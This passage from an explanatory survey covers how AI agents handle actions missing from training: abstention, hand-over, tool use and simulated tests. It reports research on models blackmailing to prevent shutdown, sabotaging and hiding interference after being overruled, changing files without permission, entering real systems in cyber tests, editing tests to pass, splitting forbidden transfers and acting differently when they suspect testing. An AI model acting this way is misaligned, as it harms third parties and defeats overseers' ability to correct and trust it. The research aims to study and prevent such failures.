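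When the queue in this model is full, the hand-over action is unavailable in deployment. This is most likely when many vehicles need help at once, for example after heavy snow. A vehicle that trained alone with its own simulated operator will never have encountered a full queue.

The choice to defer also affects what the system learns. In the setting that Saketos and colleagues study, the system finds out whether the model's answer was right only if it refers the question to an expert. If early luck makes the model look more accurate than it is, the system stops referring questions and never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a cautious lower bound on the model's accuracy, which starts at zero and rises as expert reviews come in, so the system defers a lot at first and less over time.

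Robots can also learn from records of real operators. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) applied offline reinforcement learning to past interventions, accounting for how helpful each had been and how well the robot was progressing by itself. In live missions, the learned policy made exploration more efficient and reduced unnecessary alerts. It helped novice operators more without making experts perform worse. Because the data come from people, they should include some of the delays and mistakes that a simulated operator lacks. But like other offline data, they can't show what asking for help would have achieved in situations where nobody ever intervened.

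### Why language models guess

For a language model, the simplest hand-over action is to answer "I don't know". The model can always give this answer, but training may not reward it for doing so.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so abstaining is never the best choice. Of ten popular tests examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers who optimise for such tests will tend to produce models that guess.

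Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50% and 9 for a target of 90%. For 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. The vehicle's 3% risk threshold corresponds to a target of 97% and a penalty of about 32. A model can adjust to a target that is stated. If the penalties are hidden, no single model that makes mistakes can be best for both a pub quiz and a drug dose, where mistakes matter much more.

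Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, provide experimental evidence that training can reduce a model's tendency to abstain. They used reinforcement learning to train four small language models on mathematics problems. The prompts told the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but the standard version of the training treated every problem as answerable, so saying it never earned a reward. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, refused 30% of the unanswerable problems in a separate test before training and 8% afterwards.

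The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the models for refusing those. The same model now refused 85% of the unanswerable test problems. It also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9% after standard training, although it had been trained only on mathematics. However, its accuracy on answerable problems fell from 90% to 85% on a set of school-level questions and from 57% to 50% on a harder set. The smallest model barely changed when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, and needed 30%.

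These results are direct evidence that an option has to be useful in training, as well as available, for a model to keep using it. However, the reward gives nothing for refusing an answerable problem, so a model with a 5% chance of solving one that is clearly answerable should guess. The training mainly teaches a model to recognise questions with no answer, but recognising questions it is likely to get wrong is often more important for safety.

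### When abstaining takes over

Penalising mistakes to close that gap can produce a model that abstains from almost everything. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied models that earn 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a mistake. In theory, such a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), the same rule as a confidence target.

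If most of the training questions are so hard that answering everything loses points on average, each mistake makes the model less likely to answer any question, including the easy ones, much as in valid action suppression.

The model then has trouble recovering, because each expected update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.001. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, but its effect on each update shrinks by the same factor. The average reward still rises from a negative number towards zero, so the model appears to be improving.

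Che and colleagues produced this collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In all three runs, its median probability of answering on 500 questions it could answer well fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a larger model also collapsed within ten steps and took more than 6,000 steps to recover.

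*KARL* (2026) reports excessive early abstention with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model abstains in every sampled response to a question, all the responses earn the same reward and it has nothing to learn from. *TIAR* (2026) points out that these rewards also fix the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, however hard the questions are. Developers can move the threshold by changing the reward for abstaining, as *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) does, but that alone doesn't guarantee that training will reach the right policy. Collapse isn't inevitable. Che and colleagues note that some projects have reduced false answers with the same three rewards, perhaps because answering everything did not lose points on their training questions. Che and colleagues built their own mixtures to meet that condition, and both of their models came from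 one family.

The proposed remedy is to take abstention out of training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence c, and it receives a reward of 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time maximizes its expected reward by reporting 0.7. In deployment, a fixed rule withholds any answer whose confidence is below the threshold. The model also needs a separate reward for being right. Otherwise, on a question it has a 30% chance of getting right, it would receive an average of 0.79 for honestly reporting 0.3, but 1 for deliberately answering wrong and reporting zero confidence.

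With this method, the smaller model answered about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model ended up answering 98%, with 94% accuracy.

The system abstains in deployment and never in training, but this doesn't contradict the case for matching action sets, because a fixed rule, rather than the model, determines when to abstain. The rule uses a confidence score that was checked against real outcomes during training. The method suits single questions, where abstaining ends the task. A vehicle also has to learn how to approach an obstacle while help is still possible and what to do while it waits, and it can't learn either from a confidence score.

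### Flagging an impossible task

A language-model agent working through a multi-step task may need a way to stop partway. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested how agents behave when given this option. They altered programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them.

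The agents already had strict instructions, adapted from a prompt that told them to stop and report flawed tests. But the program kept sending failed work back for another attempt, so an agent could not end the task by stopping and explaining the problem. In another experiment, agents could submit a phrase that flagged the task for human intervention and ended the run immediately. On 349 tasks with contradictory tests, this option reduced the cheating rate from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. The effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Performance on the original, solvable tasks fell slightly.

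Part of the drop could come from shorter runs, since an agent that has left can't cheat later. But shorter runs are unlikely to explain most of the drop, because allowing several attempts instead of one raised the cheating rate by only five percentage points on average across the models tested.

The experiment changed the agents' options and instructions at test time without retraining any model, so it is only indirect evidence about training. It shows that some models use a hand-over action when one is available and explained to them, but not how their earlier training affected this or why Claude Opus 4.1 responded so differently.

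*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) comes closer to answering the training question. It gives agents a tool for asking a person and rewards them for each well-judged question, with a safeguard against policies that never ask. After reinforcement learning, agents asked fewer unnecessary questions on new tasks, missed fewer necessary ones, and solved more of the tasks. Agents trained only on database queries became better at asking for help with software engineering, and vice versa. This suggests that developers may not have to train agents on every situation in which they should ask. However, both kinds of task are programming, where little usually happens while the agent waits for a reply, and a vehicle waiting in a narrow lane may not have time for one.

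## Language-model agents that gain tools after training

A developer can give a language model a new action by editing a few lines of text. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an ordinary chat model with a minimal *harness*, a program that inserts descriptions of some tools into the text the model reads. The model can then reply in words or write a structured call to one of the tools. In a deployed product, the harness carries out the call. The same model can therefore answer questions in one product and send bank transfers in another without further training.

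### What counts as an action

Formally, each action of a language model is a *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The state is all the text so far, including instructions, tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls. At each step, the policy gives a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary V. On this description, the action sets always match:

A_train(s) = A_deploy(s) = V

In practice, people care about whole messages, commands and tool calls. If a call c consists of the tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, its probability is

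π(c|s) = π(t₁|s) × π(t₂|s,t₁) × … × π(tₙ|s,t₁,…,tₙ₋₁)

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences of 20 tokens. Training can cover only a tiny fraction of them, so the model has to generalise nearly all the time.

Connecting a language model to a payment system changes what some sequences do without changing the model's vocabulary. The sequence "transfer(1000)" was only text during training, but it moves $1,000 once the system is connected. The transfer is therefore a missing action, even though the model could always write the command, and comparing vocabularies would not reveal this difference.

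Comparing lists of tools works better but can also mislead. A browser adds only a few commands, such as opening an address and clicking a button, but they let the agent reach shops, mailboxes and government forms. An agent that runs commands on a computer also gains options when someone connects that computer to another network, even though its tools and their descriptions stay the same.

A language model has a better basis for using a new tool than the vehicle had for using its untrained "reverse" output. It reads the tool's description and has learned from a great deal of text about similar tools, so it may use the tool competently on the first attempt. Whether it will hold back when it should is less clear. Suppose safety training in chat leaves a model with a logit of 5 for starting a refusal to a harmful request and 0 for starting a helpful answer, so that it refuses 99.3% of the time.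 Connecting a tool gives the model a third way to begin, which is to call the tool. If the logit for that is 6, the model calls the tool 73% of the time and refuses only 27% of the time, although it still prefers refusing to answering by the same margin. Training without tools never compared refusals with tool calls, so it did not correct the tool call's higher logit.

### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

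*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the exercises meant to teach harmless behaviour were chats without tool calls. In tests with fictional scenarios, these models sometimes took drastic actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. The researchers concluded that a gap in safety training was largely responsible, rather than training that had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Where safety training gave too little guidance, the models seemed to fall back on patterns from ordinary text, including science fiction about untrustworthy AIs.

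Independent researchers have since compared how models respond to harmful or forbidden requests with and without tools. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested models in a simulated bank that capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting larger payments. In text alone, Llama 3.1 70B never gave advice that broke the rules, and Mistral 7B did so for no more than 18% of requests of any type. With a payment tool, Llama made or attempted forbidden transfers for 63% of plain requests and 85% of those that described the payment as an internal adjustment. For Mistral, the figures were 0% and 76%. In one example, a model without tools refused to send $2,000 because of the limit, but with the tool it sent $1,000 twice.

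These differences are large, but the experiment covers only one task and two older models, and it compares advice with action, since a model without a payment tool can't make a forbidden payment. The type of request also mattered in ways that are hard to explain. When the request described an emergency, Llama broke the rules in only 12% of cases. Yu and colleagues also report that, for one type of request, Llama attempted forbidden transfers 82% of the time but completed them 41% of the time, perhaps only because half of the runs with tools blocked such transfers.

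Gupta and colleagues more cleanly isolate the failure of refusals to carry over to tool use, because they count only harmful requests that a model had refused in chat. They gave each of five open models 384 such requests, covering finance, healthcare, education and law, and then repeated each request with tools available. They used twenty fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it asked for protected patient data or skipped a required approval. The last two columns show how often this failure occurred under a neutral system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) and under one with explicit safety reminders.

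| Model | Refused in chat | Refused requests that led to an unsafe call | Neutral prompt | Safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 requests in chat but made an unsafe tool call for about 150 of them when it had tools. Llama refused at nearly the same rate in chat, but its failure rate with tools was less than half as high, so developers could not have learned from a chat test which model was safer with tools. Part of the failure may come from wording, because the two versions of a request had the same purpose but only the version with tools named specific tools, and that alone could make a model more inclined to act.

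Earlier work had found a direction in a model's internal activations along which the signal is stronger when the model refuses. The researchers also measured this signal, and in four of the five models it weakened when tools were present. In all five, a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls. A randomly chosen unsafe run had a weaker signal than a randomly chosen safe one 76–86% of the time. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. It rarely led to a safer call. The refusals learned in chat thus seem to depend partly on internal features that tool descriptions disturb.

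The gap also appears in more capable models. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six of them in February 2026 with simulated tools from six regulated fields. They scored the tool calls and the final message separately, which let them count runs in which a model refused in words but also attempted the forbidden call. Under a prompt that encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times, and 211 of those refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 7%. In some runs, the model may have made an exploratory call and refused after seeing the result. Even so, a reviewer reading only the final messages would have counted all 211 runs as safe.

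Instructions made a large difference here too. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs with a neutral prompt and 73% when prompted to check that each action was authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 80% to 95%. A filter that blocked forbidden calls reduced how often private data appeared in the models' replies but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted the calls, so, as with the shields described earlier, the system would look safe only while the filter worked.

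Cartagena and Teixeira caution that Claude's lead mostly reflects how seldom it used tools. It made no call in 74% of runs with a neutral prompt. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. That comparison may be too harsh on Claude, because in four of the six fields any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so making no call was the right response to a harmful request. A model that avoids tools for harmful requests should still use them for legitimate ones. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, Command R called a tool for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. It also made a call for just 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Its low failure rate in the table is therefore due in large part to how rarely it used tools at all.

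Using tools safely also involves more than refusing requests. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the results. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. One asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose, so a careful agent would check the medical records first. Another reports a fire, and refusing to send firefighters could be one of the most dangerous responses. All 19 open models that Plaut tested scored poorly on safety. They typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering the information they needed. This habit is more dangerous in an agent that can change a patient's dose than in a chat model, whose poor answers the user can correct.

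### Training that did carry over

Plaut then trained four of these models, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, on pairs of recorded runs in which one run was safer than the other. The models behaved much more safely on tasks left out of training, and 84% of the gain remained after a second round of training aimed at helpfulness. However, safer models were consistently less helpful. Across all the training schemes, a straight line relating the two scores accounted for 77% of the variation. Some of the recorded runs were both safe and helpful, such as those in which the agent gathered information and then offered the user clear options without acting, but none of the schemes led the models to adopt that strategy reliably.

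Plaut trained models with simulated tools, but Kutasov and colleagues found that training on certain conversations can also change what a model does with tools. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios where it could reach a goal by using blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it initially misbehaved in 22% of runs. Their first remedy, training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation, lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such transcripts lowered it to about 1%.

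They then got about the same result from chats in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These chats contained no tool calls and totaled 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the larger set of scenarios. In the full procedure, a model rewrote each answer to fit the written principles that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. In a separate experiment, training on text with no conversation in it, which combined documents about the constitution with stories about well-behaved AIs, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

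In another experiment, researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to existing safety exercises, leaving the users' requests unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request, but misbehaviour in the agent scenarios still fell faster during training, by a small but significant margin. This may be because the model learned to behave safely in the presence of tool descriptions, which would otherwise have been new to it. But the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the result doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

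These successes are compatible with the failures that Gupta and colleagues measured. Training that mainly teaches a model to produce a refusal may affect little beyond text, whereas training on *why* an action is wrong gives it reasons to apply when choosing a tool call. Kutasov and colleagues favour this explanation but acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their methods work. They also measured different behaviour, since their scenarios tempt a model to misbehave on its own initiative, while the refusal tests ask it to carry out a harmful request. Their experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and its own tests, and no outside group has repeated them on other models.

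Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so later tests give some idea of how far the improvement extends. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated AI laboratory in which managers had overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and concealed the interference in 11. The five Claude models never hid what they did, but each placed holds or changed files without permission in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs. The researchers had searched for a scenario that would produce such failures, partly by trying versions on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use or rank the models. They do show that models that almost never misbehave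 in one set of scenarios may still frequently overstep their authority in another.

### A test that offered more than its designers intended

The studies so far compare options that the researchers had chosen and understood. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the models had more options than anyone had assumed. Irregular, a partner company, had built exercises to measure how well Claude models could break into computers in a fictional setting. The prompts described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems. Those systems belonged to three organisations.

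A similar mistake would be to test the delivery vehicle on a closed track, tell it that every pedestrian is a dummy, and leave the gate to the street open. The same commands that were safe on the track could then make it hit real people. In Anthropic's tests, the models' commands were also the intended ones, so comparing tool lists would not have revealed the problem. The companies had misjudged which machines those commands could reach. The prompts also set no limits on where the models should look, so nothing marked the real systems as out of bounds. Anthropic accepts that checking every connection beforehand and monitoring the runs in real time would have made the incidents less likely.

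The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real and carried on, in two of them after reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted at first that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' calendars showed 2026. An internal research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. It was the newest of the three, which may be a sign of progress, but Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents.

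In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first review had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model had accidentally made its task impossible, and it tried eight times to exit the task but couldn't. It then looked for other ways to finish. A working exit, like the hand-over actions described earlier, might have prevented the incident. When Anthropic later questioned the model about its target, 79% of its answers described a system built for the exercise, and the other 21% described a real machine that was still part of the exercise. None said that the system probably belonged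 to an unrelated organisation.

Anthropic considers the three incidents disclosed in July closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. There is no independent verdict yet. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks.

CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes one of Anthropic's remedies, a classifier that detects when a model unexpectedly gains internet access, then blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. This checks the options an agent actually has, whatever its designers believe. But knowing an agent's options isn't enough to make it safe. CNA also reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in tests where Britain's AI Security Institute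 had deliberately given it access.

### Options too dangerous to offer for real

Developers can close many gaps by letting an agent practise with the real tool. They can't do this with an option whose misuse would be catastrophic, such as control of a power grid or the ability to switch off the systems that monitor the agent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) discusses this limit in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. He calls an input *dangerous* if it gives an AI options for rogue behaviour. The AI's motivations have to produce safe behaviour on every dangerous input it actually meets, including the first.

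The vehicle that estimated the value of reversing at zero corrected that estimate after two accidents. An agent with a catastrophic option can't learn from such accidents, so its restraint has to generalise from other choices. Developers can leave the option out of deployment as well as training, which is the sensible choice for many tools. But this only works for options they know about, and the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 show that an agent may find others.

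Carlsmith's requirement covers only the dangerous inputs that an AI actually meets, not every conceivable one, but each new tool adds to them. He also acknowledges a concern that if a principle rules out the preferred plan of an AI with long-term goals, the AI may turn to the nearest plan that the principle allows. For example, an AI limited to $1,000 per transfer might make two transfers of $1,000. Yu and colleagues had explicitly forbidden such splitting, but one of their models still did it.

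Developers can instead offer a simulated version of the dangerous option. The agent sees a switch that appears to turn off its monitor, and the software records whether the agent uses it but turns nothing off. The simulation can be fairly crude if the agent should *never* take the option. The agent only has to learn to leave the switch alone, so making the choice look real matters more than simulating its consequences accurately. The delivery vehicle needs accurate practice because it should sometimes reverse and has to learn when. A crude simulation is also harder to justify for other options that are sometimes right, such as dispatching firefighters.

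The training results give some support to simulation. Plaut's models became safer on unseen tasks after training on runs with simulated tools, and if chats without tools can improve an agent's behaviour, realistic practice ought to help too. But Plaut, like Kutasov and colleagues, also measured the improvement in simulations, so neither study shows what the models would do with a real payment system or monitor.

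Developers can also run enough simulated trials to test for rare failures. If an agent never makes the dangerous choice in 30,000 independent trials, developers can be 95% confident that it would make that choice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 similar situations. This inference fails if the agent can tell the trials from reality and behaves differently in them.

### Whether a model can tell a simulation from reality

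The rules "never switch off the monitor" and "never switch off the monitor in a simulation" earn the same reward in simulated training, so, as with the paired goals discussed earlier, the reward can't determine which one a model learns. Only a model that can recognise simulations could follow the second rule, so the problem is likely to grow as models become more capable.

Its effect on testing depends on how often the model recognises a simulation. Suppose it does so in a share d of trials and always behaves well in those, but otherwise makes the dangerous choice with probability f. The failure rate in testing is then

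(1 − d) × f

Suppose a model fails in 10% of the trials it takes to be real and in none of those it recognises as simulations. If it recognises 60% of the trials, testers see a failure rate of 4%, which is too low but still alarming. If it recognises 99.9%, they see 0.01%, and 1,000 trials would probably show no failures. Imperfect simulations are therefore useful for finding problems, as long as the model doesn't recognise a fair share of them.

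Current models differ widely in how often they say they might be in a test. In the laboratory scenario, Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 5, and every model from other companies in at most 2. These numbers are best read as minimums, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. The researchers therefore don't treat silence as proof that a simulation convinced the model.

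Evidence is mixed on whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. In a 2025 study of simulated scenarios, Anthropic found that a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. That pattern would make simulated tests too reassuring. However, the model's statements weren't assigned at random, so something else may have influenced both the statements and the behaviour. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not follow the pattern. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a test and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much.

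In the incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, models made the opposite error and treated real systems as simulated. These exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing target was not by itself a sign that anything had gone wrong. Models with long experience of simulations may also become too quick to dismiss odd events as staged, although nobody seems to have tested this.

Developers can't avoid the problem by training an agent to disregard whether a situation is real, because the attack it should make on a simulated target in a hacking exercise would be a crime against a real company. Anthropic suggests that the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. With a list of those systems, an agent can check a target without guessing whether it is in a simulation, but only if the people who write the list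 know what the agent can reach.

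## Training a policy for action sets that change

A language model can read a list of its tools or of the systems it may touch. Most other trained agents have no such input, only a fixed list of outputs. Some researchers instead build policies that receive the list of available actions at every step, along with the state. They write such a policy as

π(a | s, A),

the probability of action a in state s when the available actions are those in A. Actions outside A have probability 0, as they would under a mask. If the delivery vehicle's radio link fails, the software removes "call an operator" from A.

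The list of available actions has to be correct, so the software must either check availability directly or predict it, for example with the validity classifier described earlier. The agent also needs a way to find out what a new action does.

### Choosing among unfamiliar tools

Jain and colleagues trained policies of this kind and tested them on actions that had never appeared in training. Their main test was CREATE, a set of physics puzzles in which the agent steers a ball to a goal by placing tools such as cannons, fans and trampolines in its path. Their method has four steps.

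1. *Observe.* Away from the puzzle, a program sends a test ball at each tool from various directions and speeds and records the ball's path. No reward is involved.
2. *Encode.* A network compresses all the paths recorded for tool i into a short list of numbers, cᵢ. It learns to do this by reconstructing the paths from cᵢ, so the numbers have to capture how the tool generally behaves.
3. *Score.* A second network takes cᵢ and the state and returns a score for tool i. The same network scores every tool, including new ones, and a softmax over the available tools turns the scores into probabilities.
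4. *Vary the set.* Each training episode offers a random selection of the training tools. An agent that always had its favourite tool would have little reason to learn about the others.

Jain and colleagues also added an entropy bonus and used a separate set of actions to choose which version of the policy to keep. They tried the method in four environments, using about half of the actions for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for the final test.

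| Environment | What the agent chooses | Number of actions | What it learns from beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREATE | a tool and its position | 2,111 | paths of a test ball |
| Shape Stacking | a block to drop on a tower | 810 | pictures from several sides |
| Grid World | five moves through a lava maze | 1,024 | paths in an empty grid |
| Recommender System | a product to show a user | 10,000 | ready-made descriptions |

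The method beat the alternatives on unseen actions in all six tasks of the main comparison. One alternative trained an ordinary policy with a fixed list of outputs and, in testing, replaced each action it chose with the most similar new one. It did well in training but poorly in testing, because two tools can be similar overall yet differ in the one respect that matters for the puzzle. Similarly, leaving out the random selections raised scores in training but lowered them on new actions.

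The method also saved a lot of training. In one CREATE puzzle, a policy trained from scratch on the new tools needed about 3 million steps to match what the pretrained policy achieved without further training. A conventional policy already trained on the old tools still needed more than 1 million.

Performance declined gradually as the test tools became less like the training tools. When whole classes of tools, such as fans and conveyor belts, appeared only in testing, the agents still solved a reasonable share of the puzzles, but the gap between training and test performance widened. The agents sometimes failed because they misjudged which way a conveyor belt moved, a mistake equivalent to confusing reverse with forward in a vehicle.

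The observations also take effort to collect, and Jain and colleagues used 45 for each CREATE tool. *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations* (Alchihabi, Zhang and Guo, 2025) tests a method, AGLO, that uses five to nine. AGLO compares observations across tools to make the encodings more distinct, and blends the encodings of pairs of training tools so that the policy trains on a wider range. The table shows how often the ball reached the goal when every available tool was new.

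| Puzzle | Earlier encoder, 5 observations | AGLO, 5 observations | Earlier encoder, 9 observations | AGLO, 9 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 3% | 23% | 5% | 21% |
| Navigate | 2% | 13% | 0% | 16% |
| Obstacle | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |

Blending made the largest difference. Without it, AGLO's success rate in the first row fell from 23% to 7%. The puzzles are hard, with 50 tools to choose from, so a low success rate doesn't mean that the agent understood nothing about its tools. But even in the best result, the agent failed in more than three out of four episodes.

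### When an action may be unavailable

An agent that can predict exactly what an action does may still be unable to predict whether the action will be available when needed. Suppose the delivery vehicle can reach a customer in 30 minutes by the main road or in 20 minutes over a swing bridge. If the bridge is closed, the vehicle has to turn back, and the trip takes 50 minutes.

If the bridge is always open, the vehicle should take it. If the bridge is open only half the time, that route takes 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 35 minutes on average, so the 30-minute main road is better. If the bridge is open on a fraction p of trips, the average is 50 − 30p minutes, which is faster than the main road only when p is above two thirds.

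Ordinary Q-learning underestimates the travel time if it takes the maximum over every action listed for the next state, because it then assumes that the bridge is open on every trip. Boutilier and colleagues restrict the maximum to the actions that were available at that step. The half of trips with the bridge open then move the estimate towards 20 minutes, and the other half move it towards 50. The agent doesn't need to be given the probability that the bridge is open, but the training records must include the set of available actions at every step.

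Boutilier and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best policy is a ranking of the actions in each state, from which the agent takes the highest-ranked one available. If actions become unavailable independently of one another, and the action ranked first is available with probability ρ₁, the second with ρ₂ and so on, then the value of the state is

V(s) = ρ₁Q(s,a₁) + (1 − ρ₁)ρ₂Q(s,a₂) + …

Near the obstacle, calling an operator has a value of −1 and braking hard has a value of −4. If the radio link works half the time and the brakes always work, the agent calls the operator when it can and brakes otherwise, so the state's value is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−4) = −2.5. In a test on a San Francisco road map, the method chose routes with more alternatives when a bridge was less likely to be open.

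The model's two main assumptions are that at least one action is always available and that availability may depend on the current state but not on what happened before. The second assumption can reverse the decision about the bridge. If the bridge is open or closed at random each minute, with equal probability, a vehicle that waits loses only one minute on average. The trip then averages 21 minutes, and the bridge is the better route. If a closed bridge stays closed all day, waiting is useless and the earlier figure of 35 minutes stands. Broken equipment usually stays unavailable in the same way.

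Chandak and colleagues show that the restricted maximum can also make Q-learning unstable when different states share parameters, as they do in a neural network. In their example, every reward is zero, so every correct value is zero. The estimate for "go right" is θ in the first state and 2θ in the second, and θ starts at −5. The agent goes right from the first state to the second, where "go right" is the only available action, so the update moves θ towards 2θ. With a step size of 0.1, θ changes from −5 to −5.5 and then to −6.05. If the program keeps training on this one transition, θ falls without limit.

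That is an artificial case, but the alternative they propose, a policy-gradient method for randomly available actions, has stronger convergence guarantees. In their tests, each action was available 80% of the time. Q-learning did about as well as the new method on a road map, where each estimate had its own parameter. On a maze robot with 16 unreliable actuators, Q-learning was more erratic but eventually caught up. On product recommendation, it levelled off at a lower score. The robot's actuators failed at random from one step to the next, which resembles an intermittent fault more than a permanent one.

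### When the set grows

In *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019) study agents that gain new actions over time and continue to learn. Their policy has two parts. The first maps the state to a point in a space of possible effects, such as "move a little to the left". The second selects an available action with roughly that effect.

When new actions arrive, the agent first updates only the second part. It observes which action led from one state to the next and learns to predict the action from the change. This step needs no reward, so it takes fewer trials than full reinforcement learning. The agent then improves the first part in the usual way.

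The method assumes that similar actions have similar effects. If two actions are a distance d apart in the hidden space of effects, their probabilities for the next state may differ by at most ρd in total. Chandak and colleagues use this to limit how much an agent loses by having only its current actions instead of every possible one:

loss ≤ γρεR / (1 − γ)²

Here ε measures the gaps between neighbouring actions in the current set, and R is the largest possible reward. The limit shrinks towards zero as new actions fill the gaps, but it is loose in practice. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, while no two policies can differ in value by more than 200R, so the limit is informative only when ρε is below about 0.02. It also applies only to the difference in value between the best policies for each set, so it doesn't cover harm an agent may do while learning to use a new action.

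The experiments used a maze with 256 movements, and recommendation tasks with 1,498 video tutorials on a website and 1,843 tools in editing software. Each agent started with a fifth of the actions and received the rest in four batches. The better version of the method performed almost twice as well as agents that restarted training from scratch after each batch or just added new outputs to the old network. Chandak and colleagues warn that performance tends to drop just after an addition, because the agent may at first use the new actions at the wrong moments. They don't expect the method to work well when new actions are unrelated to the old ones.

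*Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (2025) describes a similar separation, in which an encoder and a decoder translate between the policy and the current set of actions. Chandak and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the separation could also help when an action disappears, since the second part of the policy could select the remaining action with the closest effect.

### When an actuator fails

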